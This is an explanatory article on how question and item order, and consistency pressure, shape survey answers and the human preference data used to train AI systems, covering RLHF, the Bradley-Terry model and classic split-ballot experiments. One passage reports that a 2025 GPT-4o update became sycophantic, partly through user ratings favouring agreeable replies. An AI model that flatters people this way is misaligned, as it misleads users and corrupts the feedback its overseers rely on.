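# Question order effects and consistency pressure in human feedback data

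## What is a question order effect, and how is human feedback collected?

A question order effect is a change in the answers to a question caused by the questions asked before it. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, cite a 1948 experiment as an example. Interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters and let them send home what they saw. The share who said yes was 37 percent when this question came first and 73 percent when it followed a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters.

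The same dependence can enter the training of AI systems. Companies that build chatbots and coding agents pay people to judge what these systems produce, and also collect judgments from ordinary users. They then train the systems to produce more of what people judged to be good. A rater usually makes many judgments in a row, and each may affect the next. Carryover is any influence of an earlier question, item or answer on a later answer by the same person.

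### The kinds of human feedback

In a preference comparison, a rater reads a prompt (the user's request) and two responses to it, and records which response is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they have stored about a user, used a typical layout. Participants saw the two responses side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show whether people wavered at random or something in the two sessions influenced them, but it suggests that a single choice can be weak evidence of a settled opinion.

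Rating scales differ between projects. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some early work on language models used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce such answers to a binary choice before training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. Raters can also rank several responses at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

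A label or rating concerns one item at a time. The rater gives a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down, scores it from 1 to 5, or marks it as harmful or harmless. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, raters scored the overall quality of each output on a seven-point scale and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about such things as invented facts, violent content and harmful advice. Ratings can feed the same training methods as comparisons, because a developer can pair the best-rated response to a prompt with a worse-rated one. Some projects ask for a label on each step of a chain of reasoning. A related format is the rubric, a list of criteria that a grader uses to check a response. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preference comparisons are the two dominant forms of supervision for the later training of language models on tasks where no program can check the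 answer.

Other judgments come from oversight sessions, in which one person makes a series of linked judgments while supervising, correcting or approving an AI system's work. For example, a programmer working with a coding agent might accept one edit, undo the next and complain about a third. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into training signals and releases a new version as often as every five hours. To compare versions, Cursor measures how often the agent's edits stay in the user's code and how often the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

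Paid raters also make judgments in linked sequences. Lambert notes that when a rater compares two responses at every turn of a conversation, the conversation traditionally continues with the response the rater chose. The earlier choice therefore determines what the rater sees next, and it may also change the rater's standards. The recorded choices alone are not enough to separate these two effects on later judgments.

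### From a click to a trained system

OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT in three stages. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score AI responses. Finally, the language model generated responses to another set of prompts, the reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

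In that last stage, the reward model scored the responses in place of human raters, so any pattern it had learned from the raters' clicks affected the score of every new response. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shorter method, direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. This method still relies on the same kind of human answers.

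User ratings can also be one of several reward signals in the last stage. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way in an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It blamed a combination of changes, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

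### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If response *i* has the score r_i and response *j* has the score r_j, then

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

Suppose one response scores 2 and the other scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Raters would be expected to choose the first response in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same result because, as Lambert points out, only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.50.

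In training, the developer starts with the raters' choices and looks for scores that make them probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. When the scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Each training step changes the scores a little to lower the loss, and choices the model considered less probable change them more. If raters keep choosing the first response 73 times in 100, the difference between the scores settles near 1.

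The formula contains only the two scores, so it has no term for what the rater judged earlier. Adding up the losses over a dataset also assumes that the answers are independent of one another given the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's assumptions and describes it as "no annotator effects". If two pairs each have a score difference of 1, the model puts the chance that raters choose the higher-scored response both times at 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. If one person judges both pairs and the first answer makes a matching second answer more likely, the true chance could be as high as 0.73, even though the higher-scored response is still chosen 73 percent of the time in each pair.

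Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, observed that outcomes are independent when a different person makes each comparison, but probably not when one person makes several, as is normal in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues met a version of the problem when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset. Pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it learned the particulars of its training data and did worse on new cases. They solved this by processing all pairs from one prompt together. They attributed the overfitting to each response appearing in several pairs, and their fix addresses that repetition but not the effect of an earlier answer on a later one.

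Outsiders can rarely check how far the assumption fails. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify the rater, but usually don't record what the rater had seen before.

### Three meanings of "order"

Writers on human feedback use "order" to mean several things. For example, a rater might spend a morning rating a chatbot's answers to medical questions.

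The form may ask whether each answer contains invented facts, whether it gives harmful advice, and how good it is overall. A rater who has just ticked "harmful advice" may give a lower overall mark than one who gave the overall mark before thinking about harm. Survey researchers would call this a question order effect, because it arises among several questions about one item.

Raters also judge the answers in a sequence. An item order effect is a change in the judgment of one item caused by which items the rater judged before it, or by how late it comes in the session. For example, a vague but accurate answer may look good because the one before it was dangerous, or may get a careless rating because it is the eightieth of the day. This can happen even when the questions on the form stay the same.

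When a rater compares two answers, one appears on the left or comes first. A tendency to favour one of these positions is a position effect, and it can occur even in the first pair a rater sees. Swapping the answers at random balances this effect across the dataset, but the rater still judges each pair with the previous pairs in mind. A developer who reports having "randomised the order" may have only swapped answers within pairs, without randomising the order of the pairs.

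### Assimilation, contrast and consistency pressure

Carryover can move a later judgment towards the earlier item or answer, which is called assimilation, or away from it. Pew Research Center found assimilation in a November 2008 poll. When interviewers had just asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans, 81 percent of respondents said Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, compared with 66 percent when interviewers had not asked that question first.

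In a contrast effect, the judgment moves away from what came before. Stark and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a block of medium weight seems light to someone who has just put down a very heavy one. Similarly, the vague medical answer seems better when it follows a dangerous one. If the dangerous answer instead made the rater suspicious of the chatbot, and the rater marked the vague answer down too, that would be assimilation. The same pair of items can plausibly produce either effect, so it is risky to predict the direction of an order effect from the items alone. If some raters shift one way and some the other, the average may hardly move even though many individual ratings have changed.

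Consistency pressure is the pull to give a later answer that fits one's earlier answers. It may come from a person's own wish to be coherent, from what others expect, or from the rules of the task, such as an instruction to apply one standard throughout. It is one possible cause of a shift in answers, while assimilation is a direction the shift can take. The two often occur together. For example, a user who approved an agent's plan may find it awkward to reject a step that carries it out. But consistency pressure can also move a later answer away from an earlier one. A rater who gave 3 out of 5 to a response with one factual error has a reason to give less than 3 to a response with four errors, even if the second response would have earned a 3 had it come first.

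The pressure for consistency in the reporters experiment probably comes from the norm of evenhandedness, the rule that two parties should be treated alike. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters can hardly deny Russian reporters the same access to the United States. Survey researchers also call this the norm of reciprocity, which can be confusing because in everyday speech reciprocity often means returning favours. The Americans surveyed in 1948 had received no favour from Communist reporters, so gratitude isn't needed to explain their answers. The same distinction applies to feedback on AI systems. A rater who allows a joke about one political party and then feels bound to allow a similar joke about its rival is being evenhanded, while a user who gives a chatbot a thumbs up because it gave them kind replies an hour ago is returning a favour.

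### Random error and shared error

Human answers always contain some error, and developers usually deal with it by collecting more answers. This works when errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of a person who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours on one occasion and four on another, so that the average is correct. When people choose between two equally good responses, the measured percentage who prefer one of them is typically off by about 5 points with 100 independent answers and about half a point with 10,000.

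Now suppose that the order of the task pushes every rater slightly towards the same response, so that it wins 53 percent of the time when it should win 50. With 100 answers, the extra 3 points are smaller than the typical random error. With 10,000, they are six times that error, so the larger dataset makes the wrong conclusion, that one response is better, look certain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how a shift of this size affects a reward model. If the model fits the 53 percent exactly, the difference between the two responses' scores goes from 0 to 0.12. This is a small change for one pair, but it can matter if the same kind of response gains the same advantage across thousands of prompts. Their paper is about raters under stress and its numbers are illustrative, but the calculation applies to any shift that raters share. They also consider raters whose errors are partly similar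 because they work under the same conditions. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the answers carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

Whether an order effect acts like random error or shared error depends largely on how the developer arranges the task. If every rater sees the items in the same order, the vague answer always follows the dangerous one and gains an advantage in every rating, which the reward model cannot distinguish from quality. If each rater sees a different random order, the neighbouring items vary and much of the effect becomes noise. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counts presentation order among the features that a model should not learn from variation in people's answers.

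Some of the order effect may remain even when each order is given to half of the respondents. On the 1948 figures, a survey that did this with the two reporter questions would have found that 55 percent of Americans wanted to admit Communist reporters. That is the average of the 37 and 73 percent from the two orders, and it matches neither group's opinion.

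## What have surveys shown about question order?

Survey researchers usually look for question order effects with a split ballot. They divide a sample at random, ask each half the same questions in a different order, and compare the answers. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, counted nearly 100 studies of order effects, most of them split ballots. He complained that researchers kept proving that particular effects existed without learning much about their causes.

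### The reporters experiment

About 1,200 Americans took part in the 1948 reporters experiment, which Hyman and Sheatsley published in 1950. Support for admitting Communist reporters rose from 37 to 73 percent when that question came second. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, and Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, tabulated the answers of 344 people to both questions. This time 57 percent would admit Communist reporters when that question came first, and 76 percent when it came second. Answers about American reporters moved the opposite way. Some 83 percent thought a Communist country should admit them when this question came first, but only 66 percent when it came second. (These percentages follow Smith's text, because the column headings in his table appear to be swapped.)

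The order effect for Communist reporters shrank from 36 points to 19 between the two surveys, almost entirely because support rose by 20 points among people who heard the Communist question first. Support among people who heard it second hardly changed. By 1980 more Americans would admit Communist reporters without first being asked about American reporters, so asking that question first changed fewer answers.

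In 2014 Klein and colleagues published a rerun of the experiment in 36 samples, 25 of them American, with North Korea or another country in place of the Communist countries. Stark and colleagues point out that the effect was statistically significant in only 36 percent of the samples, although it was very clear when Klein's team pooled them. Most samples were too small to be conclusive. In 28 of the 36, fewer than 75 people heard each order, and even with 75 per order, a difference has to be about 16 percentage points to be significant. The results from Italy, Turkey and Malaysia were far from significant, but each came from fewer than 150 people, so they are weak evidence that the effect is absent there.

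### Unions, businesses and evenhandedness

A 1947 Gallup poll asked 2,634 Americans whether labor unions should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates, and whether businesses should. Schuman and Ludwig reported the results in 1983. Support for union spending was 23.2 percent when that question came first and 16.3 percent when it came second. Support for business spending was 13.3 percent when that question came first and 23.6 percent when it came second.

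Each half of the sample treated the two groups much alike. Among people who heard the union question first, support was 23.2 percent for unions and 23.6 percent for businesses. Among those who heard the business question first, it was 13.3 percent for businesses and 16.3 percent for unions. People seem to have allowed the second group about as much as they had allowed the first. Schuman and Ludwig attributed this to the norm of evenhandedness, since unions and businesses are traditional opponents.

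Stark and colleagues set out three conditions for an effect of this kind. People must accept the norm in principle. They must favour one party over the other, since otherwise their first answer contains no favouritism to correct. Finally, the norm must come to mind only at the second question, because someone who thinks of it at the first will be evenhanded whatever the order.

To test this, they ran classic question-order experiments between 2013 and 2015 on 25,640 people in 12 countries, mostly online. They ran the contributions experiment in 11 samples from ten of those countries. In seven of these samples, people supported one side more than the other when each question came first. The table shows the change in support, in percentage points, when a question moved from first place to second.

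| Country | Favoured side | Change for the less favoured side | Change for the favoured side |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unions | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Canada | Unions | +5.9 | −5.4 |
| Netherlands | Unions | +4.2 | +1.0 |
| United Kingdom | Unions | +5.2 | −2.0 |
| Denmark | Businesses | +5.2 | +1.7 |
| Taiwan | Businesses | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Iceland | Businesses | −0.1 | +4.3 |

The less favoured side gained four to six points everywhere except Iceland. The favoured side lost a statistically significant amount of support only in the United States and Canada. Elsewhere, people who noticed they were treating the two sides differently seem to have extended a permission more readily than they withdrew one. Iceland doesn't fit the theory, because asking about unions first raised support for businesses, which people there already favoured.

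In the other four samples (two from Germany, one each from Norway and Sweden), neither side had a significant lead and the order had no significant effect. This supports the second condition, though the Norwegian evidence is weaker. Norwegians favoured unions by 4.4 points, close to the 4.6 points that counted as a preference in the larger Dutch sample, and their answers also moved two to three points in the expected directions. With more respondents, Norway might have been included in the table.

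The evidence mostly went against the third condition. If educated people are more likely to think of the norm unprompted, question order should affect them less, and Narayan and Krosnick had found this pattern in an earlier analysis of four experiments. Stark and colleagues ran 44 tests for a difference by education and found two significant results, about what chance would produce. They also found no significant difference when they analyzed all the samples together. Schuman and Ludwig had found none in their earlier work.

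### The abortion questions

In 1979, Schuman and Presser found an effect in the opposite direction, called a contrast effect. They asked about 600 Americans whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she is married and wants no more children, and whether she should if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support in the first case was 60.7 percent when that question came first and 48.1 percent when it came second. Order barely changed support in the case of a defect, which was 84 percent in one order and 83 percent in the other.

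This effect has also proved more robust than the one in the contributions experiment. Stark and colleagues put the two questions to 14 samples, and support for the married woman fell in 13 of them. The drop ranged from 3.4 points in Sweden to 20.8 in one of the German samples. The exception was Japan, where the translated question left out the word "legal" and, unlike anywhere else, interviewers collected all the answers face to face.

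Schuman and Presser explained the effect as subtraction. After a question about birth defects, people may assume that the next question covers every reason except that one, and a woman's case for abortion looks weaker without its most widely accepted reason. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, suggested the same explanation for an order effect in answers about driving. When a general question about driving standards came first, 34 percent of people said that standards had fallen, compared with 27 percent when it followed a question about young drivers. The order affected only people aged 45 or over, perhaps because those who had already answered about young drivers left them out of the general question.

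Two findings count against the subtraction explanation for abortion. Bishop and colleagues asked people in 1985 why they supported or opposed abortion for the married woman, and nobody mentioned birth defects. Smith divided the 1979 respondents by their answer about a defect. Support for the married woman fell by 13.1 points among those who accepted a defect as a reason and by 12.8 points, from 19.2 to 6.4 percent, among those who rejected it. Support in the second group should not have fallen at all, because people who rejected a defect as a reason had nothing to subtract. That group had only about 50 people in each order, so the close match between the two figures is partly luck.

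Perceptual contrast avoids this difficulty. Even someone who opposes abortion in both cases may see a serious defect as the stronger reason, which may make the wish for no more children seem weak by comparison. But this explanation works only if people see a difference between the reasons, and in Scandinavia they apparently didn't. Among Danes, 91 percent supported abortion in each case when that question came first. Their support for the married woman still fell by 9.9 points when the question about a defect came before it. Stark and colleagues reply that a yes-or-no question may not capture the difference, just as a person might call two stones "heavy" although one weighs far more.

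Smith proposed that the order changes what people understand the question to mean. People who hear it alone may think of many reasons for not wanting a child, including hardship and illness, but after a question about one special circumstance, it seems to be about a woman who simply wants no more children. This shift in meaning would affect people whatever they thought about defects, and it would occur in Denmark too. However, when Kalton and Schuman asked people to explain their answers, the explanations didn't differ between the two orders, though they probably would have if people had understood the question differently. The cause is still unsettled after more than forty years, even though this is one of the best-studied pairs of questions in survey research.

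### Effects that depend on the first answer

Most early studies assumed that an order effect came from the earlier question itself. Smith suspected that it often depends on how the person answered that question, and he called this a conditional order effect. He found conditional order effects in eight of the ten experiments he could check. The exceptions were the abortion pair and a pair about job discrimination.

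One of Smith's examples comes from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. Interviewers asked married people how happy their marriage was and how happy they were in general. Among people with very happy marriages, 47.5 percent called themselves very happy in general when the general question came first, and 56.1 percent did when it followed the marriage question. Among people with less happy marriages, the share rose only from 8.8 to 11.5 percent, so the topic of marriage alone doesn't seem to have raised reported happiness much. Smith notes that a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser had produced a conflicting result, so even this plausible effect is not dependable.

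Similarly, in the reporters experiment, asking about Communist reporters first lowered support for American reporters only among people who had refused to admit the Communists. In that group, support was 22 percent, compared with 40 percent among people who refused the Communists after answering the American question. This comparison is imperfect because question order also changed who refused. In one half of the sample 74 people refused, compared with 40 in the other, and the larger group must have included people who would have said yes if the questions had been asked in the other order.

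A conditional effect can run in opposite directions for different groups. The General Social Survey asked people whether they agreed with six gloomy statements, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, and how much confidence they had in major companies. Overall, hearing the gloomy statements first lowered confidence. Among people who agreed with three of the six, the share with a great deal of confidence was 33 percent without the statements and 10 percent after them. Among people who agreed with none, it rose from 40 to 51.5 percent. These groups contained between 40 and 94 people in each order, so the exact figures are uncertain. Opposite shifts like these partly cancel in the total.

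Smith found the largest shift in the middle of the alienation scale, though he had expected it among the most alienated people. He guessed that many people in the middle group lacked firm opinions and so were easier to sway. But on his measures, this group was no less interested or informed than the others.

These findings fit the idea that people adjust a later answer to an earlier one, but they don't prove it. Researchers can't assign first answers at random, and people who answer differently also differ in other ways. Smith pointed out that a question might bring the same memories and beliefs to mind whether or not a person states an opinion aloud. He suspected that stating it has a stronger effect, but said researchers had not shown this.

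### Moore's four types

In 2002 Moore sorted order effects into four types by how support changes when each of two questions is asked second instead of first. In a consistency effect, the gap in support between the two questions shrinks. In a contrast effect the gap widens, as it did from 23 to 35 points with the abortion questions. In an additive effect support rises for both questions, and in a subtractive effect it falls for both.

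Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, describe an example of a consistency effect. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was, varying which question came first. Clinton's yes share was 50 percent when his question came first and 57 percent when it came second, while Gore's fell from 68 percent to 60. The gap between them was therefore 18 points when each man's question came first and 3 points when it came second.

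Among people asked about Clinton first, 50 percent called him honest and 60 percent said the same of Gore. Among those asked about Gore first, 68 percent called Gore honest and 57 percent said the same of Clinton. Gore led by 10 or 11 points in each half of the sample, but both men were rated higher when Gore came first. The 57 and 60 percent figures come from different halves, so they don't show that people who considered both men thought them almost equally honest.

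Pairing a general question with a specific one can also produce different types of effect. In the driving question, the general judgment moved away from the specific one. But *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which the general judgment moved towards the specific one. In that poll, 88 percent of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country when they were first asked about George W. Bush's performance as president, compared with 78 percent without that question. Moore's types describe such results after the fact but do not predict which effect will occur.

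### Do other questions in between remove the effect?

The evidence is mixed on whether putting unrelated questions between two related ones removes order effects. Kalton and Schuman reported in 1982 that the abortion effect seemed to disappear when other questions separated the pair, but they called for the result to be replicated before anyone relied on it. According to Smith, a 1983 study by Schuman, Kalton and Ludwig and later work by Bishop found that order effects could persist with little or no loss even across a large block of unrelated questions.

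Tourangeau and colleagues then combined the results of several such experiments and concluded that putting other questions in between weakens order effects. Smith tended to agree. In three cases, he found that an earlier topic affected only the first question in a later series. The gloomy statements, for example, lowered confidence in major companies, which came first in a list of 13 institutions, but had no significant effect on the other 12. He thought the studies reporting great persistence might have picked unusually strong effects. Buffer questions therefore seem to help on average, but they may not help for a particular pair of questions.

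### The QQ equality

Order effects vary so much in size and direction that a regularity across them is surprising. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, found one that they named the QQ equality, for "quantum question". It concerns the share of people who give matching answers, either yes to both questions or no to both. The equality holds when this share is the same in both orders:

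P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then no to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A) + P(no to B, then no to A).

The 1980 reporters experiment is a good example. The table uses Smith's counts. Each cell gives the percentage for people who heard the Communist question first, then the percentage for those who heard the American question first.

| | Admit American reporters | Refuse American reporters |
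|---|---|---|
| **Admit Communist reporters** | 57% / 74% | 1% / 3% |
| **Refuse Communist reporters** | 9% / 9% | 33% / 14% |

The share of respondents who would admit both groups differed by 17 points between the two orders, and the share who would refuse both differed by 19 points in the opposite direction. The total share who treated the groups alike was therefore nearly the same, at 90 percent in one order and 88 percent in the other, a difference well within sampling error. The order affected whether these respondents would admit both groups or refuse both.

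Wang and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 respondents, and on two experiments of their own. Sixty-six of the surveys came from Pew Research Center and had not been selected for showing an order effect. Across those 66, the order effects were too large to be chance, but the departures from the equality were no larger than expected by chance. Inside Science reported that the equality failed, as the researchers had predicted, in a survey that placed a third question between the two.

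The prediction came from quantum probability, a branch of mathematics that physicists developed for measurements whose order matters. Wang and Busemeyer use it to represent a person's belief as an arrow in a space of possible answers. Answering a question turns the arrow to point at the answer given, and the next answer starts from that new position. In their simplified version of the Clinton and Gore poll, 70 percent say yes to Clinton when his question comes first, and 96 percent say yes to Gore when his comes first. The directions for the two men are 45 degrees apart, so after any first answer the chance of a matching second answer is one half. Asking about Clinton first gives 35 percent yes to both and 15 percent no to both. Asking about Gore first gives 48 percent and 2 percent. Matching answers total 50 percent in both cases, even though the order greatly changes the answers to each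 question.

Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, reply that none of this requires quantum probability. In their model, people follow the ordinary rules of probability with some random error, and an earlier question primes the answer to a later one. This model also produces the QQ equality, and it explains another regularity that, they argue, the quantum model cannot. When people estimate the chances of each of two events, of both happening, and of either happening, their estimates fit together on average as probability theory requires.

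An even simpler model can explain some cases. Suppose 40 percent of people just repeat their first answer, and everyone else answers as if the order made no difference. Repeaters always give matching answers, so the total of matching answers is the same in both orders. In the Clinton and Gore poll, such repetition would raise Clinton by 40 percent of the 18-point gap, or about 7 points, and lower Gore by the same amount. The actual changes were 7 and 8 points. Wang and colleagues considered this type of model too narrow, and it cannot explain contrast, because repetition can only narrow a gap. But for consistency effects, the equality does not show whether the first answer changed people's beliefs or they merely repeated it.

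The standard quantum model also has trouble when someone answers question A, then question B, and then gives the same answer to A again. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, explain that it cannot combine an order effect with reliable repetition of the first answer, and they propose a more general version that can. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, defend the standard version with an experiment on 325 people and report that answers to A did become less certain after B. The equality is a finding about survey answers, so it stands whichever model is right.

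### How common and how large are order effects?

The famous experiments overstate order effects in ordinary questionnaires, because researchers chose their questions to show an effect. Schuman and Presser looked for unplanned effects in a 1971 survey of Detroit, where earlier experiments had incidentally changed what came before 113 attitude questions. Eight of these questions showed significant differences, when chance alone would produce about six, and Schuman and Presser judged three of the eight differences to be real.

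Smith (1988) reported a larger search in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*. The survey used several question orders in 1988 and 1989, so he could compare the answers to about 500 items. He judged that 11 or 12 of them showed real order effects, averaging 7.5 points. The largest effect, 11 points, was on a question about whether most people can be trusted. Fewer people said yes after questions about crime than after questions about such things as work and whether life is exciting. From the two searches together, Smith estimated that an unexpected order effect occurs once in every 40 to 60 questions.

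This estimate is probably too low for related questions. Both surveys kept questions on one topic together in a fixed order, so neither search could detect effects within a topic, where Smith thought they were most likely. He would also have missed small effects, since only about 500 people answered each version in a given year. Order effects appear more common in the surveys that Wang and colleagues analysed, because most of those surveys reversed the order of two particular questions. In 17 of the 72 datasets, or about one in four, the order effect exceeded 0.10 on a scale where the Clinton and Gore poll scores 0.15. Pollsters may reverse questions mainly when they expect an order effect, so this proportion can't be treated as a general rate either.

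Order effects also depend on the type of question. Smith found them mostly on broad or vague questions, such as whether people are helpful, and found none on basic facts such as age or marital status. But order can affect answers about facts that people have to search their memories for. Kalton and Schuman describe a crime survey in American cities in which half of the respondents answered a long series of questions about crime and the police before being asked whether they had been victims. That half reported about 20 percent more personal crimes and 13 percent more property crimes than the other half. The extra questions may have helped people remember real incidents, in which case their answers were more accurate.

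Order effects distort comparisons less than they distort the percentages themselves, provided that everyone hears the same order. Across the countries that Stark and colleagues surveyed, national results in one order correlated with results in the other at between 0.91 and 0.99, so either order would have ranked the countries almost identically. But comparing countries that heard different orders can reverse their ranking. When the question about the married woman came first, 65 percent of Americans and 78 percent of Germans supported a legal abortion. When it came second, German support was 57 percent, and a researcher who compared that figure with the American 65 percent would conclude that Germans were less permissive.

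## Why does an earlier answer change a later one?

How a developer can prevent carryover depends on its cause. Hiding a rater's earlier answers should help if the rater copies them, but it won't help much if the earlier item changed what came to the rater's mind. Psychologists have proposed several causes, and more than one can affect the same pair of questions.

### The four steps of answering

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering an attitude question into four steps. A person interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combines them into a judgment, and reports the judgment by choosing one of the available answers. An earlier question can affect any of these steps.

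Earlier questions most affect how people interpret a later one when it is unfamiliar or vague. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress. Support was 27.5 percent when the question came immediately after a block of questions about inflation, compared with 12.5 percent after neutral questions. People apparently took the bill for a measure against inflation. Scattering the same inflation questions through the questionnaire did not raise support, which was 8.8 percent. With another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue.

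Strack and Schwarz, in *Asking Questions*, describe an experiment about an "educational contribution" that did not exist. German students were more favourable to it after estimating how much the Swedish government pays its students than after estimating American tuition fees. They assumed that students would receive the contribution after the Swedish question, and that students would pay it after the American one. A rater who has to score "helpfulness" without a definition may likewise infer its meaning from the previous question on the form.

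At the second step, people rarely recall everything they believe about an issue. They use whatever comes to mind most easily, and an earlier question can change what comes to mind. At the third step, an earlier item can supply a norm or a standard of comparison, or give one consideration more weight. In a study by Iyengar and colleagues, people watched about 40 minutes of television news and then rated President Carter. The more stories about energy they had seen, the more closely their overall ratings matched their ratings of his energy policy. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that the viewers may have thought of energy more often or given it more weight, so the second and third steps are hard to separate in this study.

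To report a judgment, a rater has to fit it to the scale. A rater who has just given a terrible response the lowest score may give a mediocre one a 3 instead of a 2. People may also edit their answers to avoid contradicting themselves or to make a good impression. These two motives can conflict. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that people with moderate views on abortion who have given several answers favoring one side may favor the other side in their next answer to avoid looking extreme. Smith could find no clear example of this in the survey literature.

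### Considerations that the first question brings to mind

In another of their experiments, Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people four questions about women's rights, four about traditional values or four neutral ones, and later asked about abortion. Support for legal abortion was highest after the women's rights questions and lowest after the traditional values questions. They had scattered the earlier questions among unrelated ones to make the connection less obvious. They concluded that the women's rights questions had made arguments for legal abortion easier to recall.

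If so, the effect should be largest among people with mixed views. Firm supporters of legal abortion think of those arguments anyway, and firm opponents have none to recall. Tourangeau and colleagues tested this in 1989 on 1,174 respondents and six issues, each of which followed either two related or two unrelated topics. *Carryover effects in attitude surveys* reports larger effects among people who described their beliefs as both mixed and important to them. Carryover can therefore occur even when people care about the issue. A conscientious rater has reasons both for and against a response that is accurate but rude, and an earlier question about tone could determine the rating.

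In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman reject the idea that most people already have a fixed opinion on each specific question. In their model, people answer from the considerations on their mind at the time. Asking them to think harder may not remove order effects. Tourangeau and Rasinski warn that if an earlier question has favoured one kind of belief, more thought may just produce more beliefs of that kind.

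People sometimes resist a consideration when they notice where it came from. Schwarz and Clore found that the weather affected people's reported satisfaction with life through their moods, unless the interviewer had mentioned the weather first. People can also overcorrect, which shifts their answers in the opposite direction and produces a contrast effect. Support for welfare spending fell when Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about it immediately after a block of questions on the government's duty to provide services such as hospitals and roads.

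On this account, the topic alone can bring beliefs to mind, so the first answer need not matter. Smith's analysis of surveys in Chicago suggests that both the topic and the answer matter. More people favoured higher welfare spending after questions about government responsibility than after questions about economic individualism. The difference was 25.6 points among people who largely agreed with the statements about government responsibility, and 9.9 points among the rest. But half of the respondents answered those statements after the welfare question, which could have influenced how much they agreed. Tourangeau's team, which collected the data, generally reported no such dependence on people's own opinions.

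### Reusing the earlier answer

People may also use the earlier answer itself as evidence. In *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, Feldman and Lynch (1988) argue that people are more likely to use an earlier answer if it is accessible (comes to mind easily) and diagnostic (seems informative about the new question), and less likely to if they have something better to go on. An answer given a few seconds ago on a related topic is accessible and seems diagnostic, and someone who has never thought about the new question may have nothing better.

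Responses to two gloomy statements in the General Social Survey fit this theory. The first was that the average person's lot is getting worse, and the second was that it is not fair to bring a child into the world. Smith found that among people who agreed with the first, 50.9 percent agreed with the second when it came immediately afterwards, compared with 31.6 percent when the questions were apart. Among people who disagreed with the first, the figures were 21.8 and 19.8 percent. The gap between the two groups was therefore 29 percentage points when the questions were together and 12 when they were apart. A researcher who saw only the results from when the questions were together would overestimate how closely the two beliefs are connected.

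Feldman and Lynch call this self-generated validity, because asking the questions creates some of the relationship that the researcher finds. The effect can extend to behaviour. *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* compares consumers who had answered a survey about what they intended to buy with similar consumers who had not. The researchers used the survey answers to estimate what both groups had intended before the survey. These estimates correlated with later purchases 58 percent more strongly, on average, among those surveyed.

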